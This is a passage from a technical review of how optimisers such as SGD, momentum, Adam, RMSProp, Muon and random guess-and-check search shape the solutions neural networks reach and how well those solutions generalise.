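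−h‖gₖ‖² + (h²/2)gₖᵀHₖgₖ

On average, then, an update lowers the loss on its own batch only if batch sharpness is below 2/h.

In experiments on three types of image classifier, mostly trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, batch sharpness rose to about 2/h and stayed there at every batch size, while the sharpness of the full loss levelled off at a lower value. The difference between the two didn't follow any simple power of the batch size.

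A ratio like this can be about 2/h even when curvature does not limit training. One variant uses the full Hessian in place of Hₖ in the numerator, averages the numerator over batches, and divides by the squared length of the full gradient. This variant is about 2/h whenever batch noise keeps SGD wandering around a minimum, however flat the minimum is, so that value shows only that the full loss has stopped falling on average.

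The stronger evidence comes from changing the settings during training. Once batch sharpness had reached 2/h, raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size made the loss spike, even though the full sharpness was below both the old and the new 2/h. The same kind of change made earlier caused no such instability. Lowering the learning rate allowed the sharpness to rise again, but the full sharpness ended lower than if training had used the smaller rate from the start, so the final sharpness depends on the history of the run as well as the final settings.

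Andreyev and Beneventano also prove that if batch sharpness is sufficiently far above 2/h, the batch gradients grow exponentially for a while, even if the full sharpness is below 2/h. They expect a mechanism like self-stabilisation to bring batch sharpness back down, but haven't proved this. Their experiments cover only image classification and SGD without momentum.

Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, ask which perfect fits SGD can remain at. They consider squared error and batches of one example, drawn with replacement. Let δ be a small displacement from a perfect fit, and fᵢ the model's output for example i. An update on that example changes δ to

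δ − h(∇fᵢ·δ)∇fᵢ

The calculation is simple if all the ∇fᵢ have the same squared length T, which is then the trace of the Hessian H. After one update, the average squared displacement is

‖δ‖² − h(2 − hT)δᵀHδ

If T is greater than 2/h, SGD moves away from the fit. Wu and Su prove that, in general, a perfect fit can be stable in this sense only if the trace is at most 2/h. Full-batch gradient descent requires only that the largest eigenvalue be at most 2/h.

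The stability limits of gradient descent and SGD can differ greatly. Suppose there are 100 examples whose gradients ∇fᵢ are at right angles to each other and have a squared length of 50. The Hessian then has 100 eigenvalues of 0.5, so the sharpness is 0.5 and the trace is 50. Gradient descent is stable for learning rates up to 4, but SGD with one example per batch is stable only up to 0.04. Full-batch training averages over the examples, which divides each one's curvature by 100, whereas each SGD update is subject to the full curvature of one example. Batch sharpness close to this fit is also 50, so both accounts give the same limit for SGD.

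In the diagonal linear networks of Woodworth and colleagues, this difference affects generalisation. Wu and Su show that the trace roughly corresponds to the L1 norm of the model's weights, and the largest eigenvalue to the size of the largest weight. Limiting the L1 norm guarantees good generalisation in this model, but limiting the largest weight does not. For two-layer ReLU networks, their guarantees cover the stable solutions of both methods.

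The stability condition applies however large the starting weights are, so it could favour good solutions even where the bias of the path doesn't. But it only rules out some solutions and doesn't determine which of the others SGD reaches. Wu and Su object that the modified-loss analyses hold only for a finite time and so can't explain where training ends up.

Noise may also start to lower the sharpness before it reaches the limit of 2/h. The penalty that Damian, Ma and Lee derived for label noise grows without bound as the sharpness approaches this limit. Damian and colleagues suggest that a similar penalty in ordinary SGD could offset progressive sharpening and hold the sharpness below 2/h, but this is only a hypothesis.

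Whether noise keeps the sharpness below 2/h depends on the type of noise. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD using batches of 16 with full-batch training plus several kinds of noise. Randomly reweighting the examples, which changes the Hessian as well as the gradient, kept the sharpness well below 2/h, but adding Gaussian noise to the gradient alone did not. Yet in the experiment by Li, Malladi and Arora, training with Gaussian noise of the same covariance as SGD's matched SGD's test accuracy. If the sharpness in those Gaussian-noise runs also rose to 2/h, SGD's flatter solutions can't be the main reason it generalises better. This remains an inference, because the two experiments used different training setups.

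## Do momentum, Adam and other optimisers carry different biases?

Sign descent changes every parameter by the same amount, h, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. On the equation θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 2, starting from zero, it raises both parameters equally and reaches (⅔, ⅔), whereas gradient descent reaches (0.4, 0.8). The model, the loss and the starting point are the same, so the difference comes from the update rule. The finite size of the steps doesn't cause it, because both paths are straight lines.

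The two rules use different measures of step size. Among small moves of a given length, the gradient descent step lowers the loss most, while among moves that change no parameter by more than h, the sign descent step does. In this example, each rule also finds the solution that is smallest by its own measure. Gradient descent finds (0.4, 0.8), which has the smallest sum of squares of any solution, and sign descent finds (⅔, ⅔), whose largest entry is as small as possible.

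### Optimisers with memory

Momentum, RMSProp and Adam all use past gradients. Momentum keeps a fading sum of them, v, and moves along it:

v ← βv + ∇L(θ),  θ ← θ − hv

The number β is between 0 and 1, and often 0.9. If the gradient g stays constant, v approaches g/(1 − β), so the effective learning rate is h/(1 − β), or 10h for β = 0.9.

RMSProp instead keeps a running average q of each parameter's squared gradient and divides by its root:

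q ← β₂q + (1 − β₂)g²,  θ ← θ − hg/√(q + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Adam combines the two ideas by replacing g in the second formula with a running average, v ← β₁v + (1 − β₁)g. It also rescales both averages early in training because they start at zero. With a steady gradient and negligible ε, v/√q is close to the sign of g, so Adam and RMSProp move much like sign descent.

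In the two-parameter example, every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), and so is every sum of past gradients. Momentum therefore ends at (0.4, 0.8), like gradient descent. Adam divides out the factor of 2, so both parameters move equally and end at (⅔, ⅔) when ε is negligible and training converges.

### Momentum and the gradient penalty

Backward error analysis compares a flow with an update that depends only on the current parameters, so momentum needs an extra step. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, first replace the optimiser with one that has no memory, plus a correction. After many steps of momentum, the parameters k steps ago were at about θ + khg/(1 − β), where the gradient was about

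g + (kh/(1 − β))Hg

with H the Hessian. Momentum gives this old gradient a weight of βᵏ. Adding up all the past gradients yields

g/(1 − β) + (hβ/(1 − β)³)Hg

Since Hg is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², momentum is close to gradient descent with learning rate h/(1 − β) on the loss

L + (hβ/(2(1 − β)²))‖∇L‖²

The finite steps of this memoryless version add the usual penalty, a quarter of its learning rate times ‖∇L‖². The total coefficient is

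h(1 + β)/(4(1 − β)²)

For β = 0.9, the penalty is 19 times that of plain gradient descent at the same effective learning rate. The old gradients were computed further uphill, so they act like the gradient computed uphill to apply an explicit gradient penalty.

We can check this on a quadratic loss with sharpness S, using hS = 0.001 and β = 0.9. Momentum eventually shrinks θ by 1.113% per step. Gradient flow at the effective learning rate shrinks it by 0.995%, and the modified flow by 1.089%, so the correction accounts for about 80% of the difference between momentum and gradient flow.

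However, the approximation holds only while hS is below (1 − √β)², which is 0.0026 for β = 0.9. Above that, momentum overshoots the minimum and oscillates, which this flow can't reproduce. Training stays stable until S reaches 2(1 + β)/h, which is 19 times the limit for gradient descent at the same effective learning rate. Momentum therefore has a much stronger penalty when steps are small, but can settle at much sharper minima when they are large.

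With batches, Cattaneo and Shigida find that memory adds a penalty on the variance of the batch gradients as well as one on the full gradient. For β = 0.9, the coefficient of the variance penalty is only a nineteenth of that of the full-gradient penalty. The experiments on batch size suggested that penalising disagreement between small batches was more useful, so a stronger penalty on the full gradient may not help much. In the follow-up, *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025), full-batch momentum is still only "roughly speaking" plain gradient descent on a modified loss.

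### Adam can work against the penalty

When gradients are shrinking, both of Adam's averages still contain older, larger values. These values make the steps longer through the numerator and shorter through the denominator. With the usual settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the denominator's effect is stronger because its average has the longer memory.

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derive the resulting correction for full-batch training. Let A₁ = (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) and A₂ = (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂), which are 19 and 1,999 at the usual settings. For parameter j, with gradient component gⱼ, the correction to the gradient is

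(h/2)[A₁ − A₂ + A₂ε/(gⱼ² + ε)] · ∇ⱼ Σᵢ√(gᵢ² + ε)

The sum on the right is a smoothed version of the one-norm, ‖∇L‖₁ = Σᵢ|gᵢ|. When every gradient component is much larger than √ε, as is usual for most of training, the modified loss is

L + (h/2)(A₁ − A₂)‖∇L‖₁

At the usual settings, the coefficient is −990h, so Adam's bias opposes reducing the one-norm. With β₂ = 0.95, which is common for language models, the coefficient is only −10h, and with β₁ = β₂ it is zero.

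| | Gradients large compared with √ε | Gradients small compared with √ε |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ < β₂ | Works against reducing the one-norm | Penalises the squared gradient |
| β₁ > β₂ | Penalises the one-norm | Penalises the squared gradient |

The second column describes late training or an unusually large ε. In both cases the denominator is almost constant, so Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum and has the same penalty. At the usual settings, the bracket in the correction turns positive only when a gradient component falls below about a tenth of √ε, which is about 10⁻⁵ for ε = 10⁻⁸.

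The one-norm is related to flatness, because changing each parameter by at most a small ρ can raise the loss by about ρ‖∇L‖₁. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore suggest this effect may partly explain why adaptive optimisers often find sharper minima than SGD and sometimes generalise worse.

Cattaneo and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. With β₁ fixed at 0.99, raising β₂ increased the smoothed one-norm and lowered test accuracy. With β₂ fixed at 0.999, raising β₁ decreased the norm and improved accuracy. Smaller convolutional networks and vision transformers behaved similarly. These results are in the predicted direction, but changing β₁ or β₂ also changes the stability of training, and they chose settings that limited large spikes in the loss. They call the evidence preliminary. Their error bound grows without limit as ε goes to zero, and they note that Adam often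 generalises better than SGD in transformers.

Lion, an optimiser found by automated search, moves each parameter by the sign of a mixture of current and past gradients. Older gradients change the size of that mixture but usually not its sign, so Lion's memory correction nearly vanishes. Cattaneo and Shigida suggest this could help explain reports that Lion generalises better than AdamW, though they didn't test the explanation.

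### Batch noise can reverse the effect

In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida average the memory correction over shuffled batches. The result depends on

Γ/(B‖∇L‖²)

where Γ is the total variance of the gradients of single examples and B is the batch size. With β₁ = 0.9, a larger β₂ weakens the preference for flat regions if this ratio is well below 0.5, and strengthens it if the ratio is well above 0.5. They recommend the usual settings for small batches and β₁ = β₂ for large ones.

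A small transformer was trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, until it overfitted. Larger values of β₂ mostly improved the best validation result for small batches and worsened it for large ones. In a 280-million-parameter language model trained for one pass over about 25 billion tokens, the effect of β₂ on sharpness also reversed between small and large batches.

The theory predicts only the direction of the effect. It replaces each parameter's ratio of noise to gradient with a single average and neglects several terms. Marek and colleagues' rule for β₂ also gives larger values for small batches, but for reasons unrelated to flatness. Better results with a larger β₂ therefore don't show that implicit regularisation caused them.

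### RMSProp at the edge of stability

Like gradient descent, RMSProp usually reaches a regime in which it oscillates. Oscillation begins when the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian exceeds 2, where each row has been multiplied by that parameter's step size, h/√q. RMSProp often reaches this threshold early, because q falls as the gradients shrink, which lengthens the steps.

The oscillations then have two effects. They enlarge the gradients, which raises q and shortens the steps, and they push the parameters towards lower curvature, as in gradient descent. A simplified RMSProp with one shared step size, based on the average of ‖∇L‖², shows how the effects combine. Its step size settles at 2/S, the largest stable value, whatever h is. With one unstable direction, the central flow is

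dθ/dt = −(2/S)(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where t counts steps and σ² is the variance of the oscillation. The learning rate now affects the path only through σ², which increases with h. A larger h often slows training at first, because the curvature penalty is stronger. Later it can speed training up, because flatter regions allow longer steps.

The full version of RMSProp behaves similarly. For a ResNet on part of CIFAR-10, removing the curvature penalty from the central flow led the flow into sharper regions, with shorter steps and slower training. This is compatible with the small-step result for Adam, which applies before the oscillations begin. The limit applies only to the rescaled curvature, so the ordinary sharpness can keep rising. These experiments cover the path and speed of training, but not whether the lower curvature improves test accuracy.

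### Steps of fixed length

Setting β₂ = 0 in the simplified RMSProp gives normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length. Every step then has length h, however small the gradient. In the model abx, one ordinary step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − h²r², where r is the remaining error, so the effect disappears as the model fits. A normalised step multiplies it by

1 − h²/(a² + b²)

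This factor doesn't depend on the error. The parameters keep jumping across the valley of perfect fits while drifting along it towards the flattest fit. Label noise has a similar effect, but this process involves no randomness.

The iterates settle only if the step size h shrinks, but if it shrinks too fast, the drift stops early. The total reduction in imbalance depends on the sum of h² over all steps, which must be infinite to remove the imbalance completely. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (Josz, 2026) proves that for the loss (ab − 1)², step sizes proportional to 1/√t or shrinking more slowly, with a small enough constant, lead to the balanced minima (1, 1) or (−1, −1) from almost every starting point.

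The general theorem requires a quantity that the discrete steps reduce near every perfect fit that isn't favoured. The reduction must be at least a fixed multiple of some power of h. Quantities that gradient flow conserves, such as the imbalance, are good candidates. The main examples have only two or three variables. The drift can also be slow. With h fixed at 0.01 and a² + b² near 4, halving the imbalance takes about 28,000 steps.

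### Muon

Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices that has become popular for training language models, extends sign descent from numbers to matrices. In its ideal form, it decomposes the gradient matrix into singular values and directions, then replaces every nonzero singular value with 1. Scaled by h, the resulting step lowers the loss most, to first order, among all steps whose largest singular value is at most h.

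The update rule affects which classifier the model approaches during training. Suppose the model has to make 2W₁₁ + W₂₂ positive, where W is a 2 × 2 matrix. Gradient descent makes W₁₁ twice as large as W₂₂, while ideal Muon makes them equal. In general, on linearly separable data, ideal Muon approaches the classifier with the largest margin among those with the same largest singular value, while gradient descent approaches the one with the largest margin among those with the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

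The software approximates the singular value calculation. It divides the gradient matrix G by ‖G‖ + ε, where ‖G‖ is the Frobenius norm and ε = 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial five times to bring the singular values close to 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that with a small enough learning rate, this version eventually approaches the same classifier as gradient descent. As the loss falls, the gradient becomes much smaller than ε, so the division gives approximately G/ε. This is close to zero, where the polynomial is almost a straight line, so each step is nearly proportional to the gradient. Adam has a similar transition when its gradients become small compared with √ε.

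This limit may have little relevance to practical training. Five applications of the polynomial multiply very small singular values by about 485, so the steps become proportional to the gradient only once it falls below roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For logistic loss and inputs of length 1, the theorem's condition also requires a learning rate below 10⁻⁹. Wu and colleagues used ε = 0.1 in their experiments with several training examples.

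Even without ε, the standard polynomial keeps the ratio W₁₁/W₂₂ in the example between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither gradient descent nor ideal Muon. Wu and colleagues can recover the ideal result with a different polynomial if they slowly increase the number of times they apply it during training. All these theorems concern full-batch linear classification.

### Memory and the order of the batches

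For SGD without momentum, changing the order of the batches affects the parameters only at order h². Memory makes the effect first order. Suppose momentum starts with v = 0 and uses batch 1 and then batch 2. To leading order, the parameters move by

−h[(1 + β)g₁ + g₂]

where g₁ and g₂ are the batch gradients. The first gradient counts for more because it also contributes to the second step. Reversing the order changes the result by hβ(g₁ − g₂). In the earlier example with two disagreeing batches, starting from θ = 0.5 with h = 0.01 and β = 0.9, this difference is about 0.027, compared with 0.0006 for SGD.

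*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a general version and tests it by replaying the same batches in different orders. The variance between orders grew roughly as h⁴ for SGD and h² for momentum and AdamW. The result covers a short stretch of training, at the end of which the optimiser's memory still holds part of the contribution from recent gradients. Repeated reshuffling can average out the differences between orders.

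The effect can still matter when comparing two runs. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 orders for each mixture. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the average difference in loss between the mixtures was 0.00083, while the standard deviation between orders was 0.00168. A comparison of one run from each mixture would favour the worse mixture 33% of the time. Detecting a difference of this size reliably would take about 65 runs per mixture, by Sweeney's formula. Single runs are therefore weak evidence for small differences between optimisers.

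### Do the trained models differ?

Pascanu, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose an optimiser partly for the kind of solution it finds, much as they choose a network's architecture. Differences between these solutions may not show up in test accuracy alone. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares SGD with L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from past gradients. With early stopping, the two had similar test performance but reached qualitatively different solutions. L-BFGS could reach a much lower training loss, but it then overfitted.

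*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) finds that different optimisers leave consistent differences in a language model's weights and activations, beyond random variation. These differences affect later training. A model forgets less during full fine-tuning if it is trained with the same optimiser as in pretraining. If optimisers differed only in speed, there would be no obvious reason for this.

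## Can networks generalise without gradient descent?

All the optimisers compared so far follow gradients, and most of the solutions they reach do well on new data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, describe the volume hypothesis: among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise take up far more of parameter space than those that don't. If this is true, the choice of optimiser may matter little, because almost any way of finding a setting that fits would work.

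The hypothesis can support two claims. The first is that networks can generalise without gradient descent. The second is that a network trained with gradient descent generalises no better than a random network that fits the same data. The first can be true even if the second is false.

The model with squared parameters, θ₁ = u₁² and θ₂ = u₂², favours sparse solutions even without training. Suppose we draw u₁ and u₂ uniformly at random and keep only the pairs that come very close to θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 2. The solutions lie on a line from (2, 0) to (0, 1), and about 41% of the random fits fall in the tenth of the line nearest either end. If we draw non-negative values of θ₁ and θ₂ directly, only 20% do. But random sampling favours both ends equally, while gradient flow from a tiny, equal start always goes to (0, 1).

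### Guessing until a network fits

Chiang and colleagues tested whether networks can generalise without gradient descent, using a method they call guess-and-check. It draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, checks whether the network classifies all the training examples correctly, and starts again if it doesn't. They used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network was LeNet, a small convolutional classifier with more than 10,000 parameters, which can fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet Chiang and colleagues found that networks produced by guess-and-check did much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained with SGD.

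The second comparison groups networks by their cross-entropy loss after normalising the weights, and compares only networks with similar losses. The weights are normalised because, once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling them up lowers the loss without changing any prediction. The paper acknowledges that SGD would do "much much better" without this grouping, because most random fits have higher normalised losses. If SGD generalises better partly because it reaches lower normalised losses, the grouping hides that advantage. Although the experiment is good evidence that networks can generalise without gradients, it is weak evidence that gradients add nothing.

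An earlier comparison, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, suggested the same conclusion. It trained a VGG image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two other methods. All the resulting classifiers generalised far better than a linear model, though not equally well.

### Does SGD find the same functions as random sampling?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared how often SGD and random sampling produce each function. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to every example in a fixed test set. For each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts, then counted how often each function came up. They used fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on two-class tasks, with data that included images, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere.

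Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process to estimate the probability of sampling each function, because sampling random networks until enough of them fitted the training data would have taken far too long. A Gaussian process describes random networks exactly only in the limit of infinite width. Among functions that fitted the data, the estimated probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The most probable functions tended to be simple and to have low test error. SGD, Adam and similar optimisers mostly found these functions, and how often they found each function correlated closely with its estimated probability.

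They conclude that the preference comes mainly from the way parameters map to functions, and that the optimiser, batch size and learning rate have smaller effects. However, most runs ended at the first epoch in which the network fitted all the training examples, leaving little time for later effects such as the slow approach to the maximum margin. The comparison also includes only functions that both methods found, for squared error, or that the optimiser found, for cross-entropy. It could miss a function that random sampling often finds but SGD never finds.

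### Why a typical fit might generalise

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) prove that a network with randomly drawn weights that fits the training data (the student) usually generalises if a much narrower network (the teacher) could have produced all the labels.

Let p be the probability that a random student computes the same function as the teacher. Guess-and-check draws such a student after 1/p guesses on average, and it stops then at the latest, because the teacher's function fits all the data. A function with a true error rate above ε fits N independent examples with probability at most

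(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ e^(−εN)

The expected number of bad fits before the search reaches the teacher's function is therefore at most e^(−εN)/p. This is small once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε. The theorem's exact condition, for a failure probability of at most δ, is

N > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε

It remains to show that p isn't too small. Suppose each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. A student with one hidden layer computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the outgoing weights of all the others are zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any value, so many more parameter settings compute a simple function than a complicated one.

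For example, suppose a teacher with 5 hidden units and a student with 1,000 both take 100 inputs and have no biases. Copying the teacher fixes 500 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing weights, so p is at least Q^(−1,500). The other 99,500 of the student's 101,000 weights are free. With Q = 4, about 21,000 examples are enough to guarantee 90% accuracy with 95% probability. A bound that counted all the student's weights would require about 1.4 million.

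The main theorem assumes that the labels contain no errors, that the teacher and student have the same depth, that each unit outputs zero when its total input is zero, and that a suitable teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that a guarantee matching ResNet-18's 30% error on ImageNet would require a teacher about an eighth as wide, with some 241,000 parameters. They can't check whether such a network exists, and the theorem covers only two classes.

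*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the result to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Exact copies of the teacher then have zero probability, so the proof counts students whose weights are close enough to give nearly the same outputs. For a teacher of width w and depth d and a student of width W and depth D, the error is at most about wdWD/N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels. If a fraction q of the training labels is wrong, the error of a suitably deep student is guaranteed to be at most roughly Wq, where W is the number of units per layer. This bound is informative only for very small q, since Wq is already 1 with 100 units per layer and 1% wrong labels. Madhow and Wang call their learning rule unrealistic, but they chose it because any generalisation it achieves must come from the architecture and the data.

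These theorems support the first claim. They also imply that, with enough data, an optimiser generalises badly only if it is strongly biased towards rare solutions. Liu and colleagues produced such a bias by starting SGD from weights trained on random labels. But the theorems give only an upper limit on the error of random fits, so SGD could still generalise better than they do.

Buzaglo and colleagues report an experiment in which random sampling and gradient descent seem to differ. They randomly sampled diagonal linear networks that fit the training data, on a task where only one input affected the target. Networks of depth 2 or 3 generalised little better than those of depth 1, and only deeper networks did clearly better. By contrast, gradient flow from a small initialisation already favours sparse solutions at depth 2.

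### What SGD adds

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the guess-and-check experiment and found that starting from weights between −1 and 1 had put SGD at a disadvantage. Those weights are large for this network, so its outputs are large too. As soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss is very low, the gradients almost vanish, and SGD practically stops. Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer doesn't change the predicted classes.

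The comparison used 2,000 LeNet networks per method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Random fits averaged 82.8% test accuracy. SGD averaged 83.6% from the original starting weights, but 96.3% from a standard initialisation. The error rate of random fits was almost five times that of SGD from the standard initialisation.

Another test used random fits as starting points for SGD. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. They ended up about as accurate on test images as networks that SGD had trained from ordinary random weights. A typical fit was therefore clearly worse than the ones SGD reached.

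Peleg and Hein then varied the size of a LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. They attribute an effect of size to the architecture if it is the same for random fits and SGD, and to the optimiser if it appears only with SGD.

| Change to the network | Random fits | SGD | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | Little change | Better | SGD |
| More depth | Worse | Worse or unchanged | Architecture |

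The probability that a random network fitted the data also stayed the same as width increased. Chiang and colleagues had reported that wider random networks generalised better, but they compared networks at equal normalised loss. When Peleg and Hein normalised by how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. Average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation, hardly changed. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since all these training sets had at most 32 images.

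*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that width can make random fits worse. It studies guess-and-check in matrix factorisation, where gradient descent from a small start tends to find low-rank matrices. As the factors become wider, the random fits' predictions for missing entries become no better than chance. With two random factors, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and different entries are uncorrelated. When the factors are very wide, the entries behave like independent normal variables, so fitting the known entries gives no information about the missing ones.

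This is consistent with the theorem about narrow teachers, because that theorem's guarantee also weakens as the student gets wider while the amount of data stays fixed. In the earlier example, two thirds of the weights that had to take particular values were the student's outgoing weights.

An architecture's bias helps generalisation only when it suits the task. In Peleg and Hein's image tasks, randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalised worse when they were deeper, but depth can help in matrix factorisation. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1, because its largest singular value dominates. If the true matrix also has rank 1, fitting enough of its entries recovers the others.

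### Beyond a few dozen examples

Random search quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. A function that assigns two labels at random fits N examples with probability 2^(−N), or about one in 4.3 billion for 32 examples. With ten classes and 30 examples, the probability is one in 10³⁰. A network's bias toward simple functions can improve these odds, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially. Even the narrow-teacher theorem only limits the average number of guesses to 1/p, which could be as large as 10⁹⁰³ in the example above.

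The direct experiments therefore don't cover training sets with thousands of images and many classes, the conditions under which networks perform best. Chiang and colleagues tried two other gradient-free methods on larger training sets. One changes a single parameter at a time, and the other tries random changes to the best network so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. However, both methods improve a network gradually and may have biases of their own, and Chiang and colleagues note that the results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

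Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 training images by estimating how common good fits are instead of waiting to find them by chance. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, from statistical physics, which moves between networks by flipping a few weights at a time. The more often it has visited a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely it becomes to move there again. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the adjustments needed to achieve this show how common each combination is relative to the others. The longest run took 645 hours.

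They compared the most common test accuracy among perfect fits with the accuracy of trained networks. The training used Adam, adapted to two-valued weights. The results for their basic network, with full-batch training, were:

| Dataset and training images | Random fit (%) | Trained (%) | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
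| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing. The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three architectures on both datasets, although it widened again between 300 and 600 for the deeper network on MNIST. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used larger training sets and found that typical fits often did as well as SGD or better.

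The trend is less clear in the error rates. On MNIST, the basic network's random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as trained networks with 30 images, but 2.2 times as many with 600. The gap in percentage points narrowed partly because both methods got closer to 100% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, training's advantage shrank by both measures. Gradient-based training was still ahead in every comparison at 600 images, so the results don't show that its advantage eventually disappears. Batch noise can't explain that advantage, because full-batch training had the higher average accuracy in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

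Another approach measures the volume around individual trained networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) finds smaller volumes around networks that generalise badly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes earlier comparisons with networks trained on additional, wrongly labelled examples. The volumes around those networks were small, which could explain why ordinary training never finds them. These measurements don't need random search, but they don't show how many regions of good or bad networks exist. Many small, bad regions could have a greater total volume than a few large, good ones.

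Random guessing can work in much larger models if it starts from pretrained weights. *Iterative RandOpt* adds random noise to the weights of a language model with seven billion parameters, keeps the versions that do best on a task, combines their answers by majority vote, and distils them into a single model. Repeating this process gave 92.9% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and beat several standard training methods that used the same amount of computation. But gradient-based pretraining produced the starting weights, so the result doesn't show that random guessing could have found them.
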